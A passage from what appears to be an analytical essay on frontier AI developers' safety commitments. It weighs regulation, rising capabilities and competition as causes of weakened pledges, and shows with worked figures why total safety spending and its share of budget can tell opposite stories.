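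New laws had the opposite effect. The Index notes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so some of the improvement probably reflects legal duties rather than a race for a good reputation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place. These influences have conflicting effects, and all frontier developers have faced them, so none can serve as a comparison group.

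The models also became more capable. A promise that was easy to keep in 2023, when no model was near the danger threshold, could have become hard to keep by 2026 even with the same number of rivals. A monopolist might also have withdrawn it, but could not have argued that pausing would let a careless competitor take the lead, and Anthropic put that argument at the centre of its new policy. Competition was therefore probably a cause, though how much it contributed is unknown.

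Growth also complicates the question of spending. If a developer spends $10 billion a year, 5 percent of it on safety, and three years later spends $60 billion, 2 percent of it on safety, its safety budget has risen from $500 million to $1.2 billion while safety's share of spending has fallen by more than half. The company would be right to say that it has more than doubled its safety investment, and so would critics who say that safety has become a lower priority.

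Total safety spending is the better guide for basic research, because a method for detecting deception costs about the same to invent whether the company has one product or ten. Testing and monitoring have to grow with the number of models and users, much as maintenance grows with the number of flights, so spending on them should be compared with the amount of activity. If that budget doubles while activity grows sixfold, spending per unit of activity falls by two-thirds.
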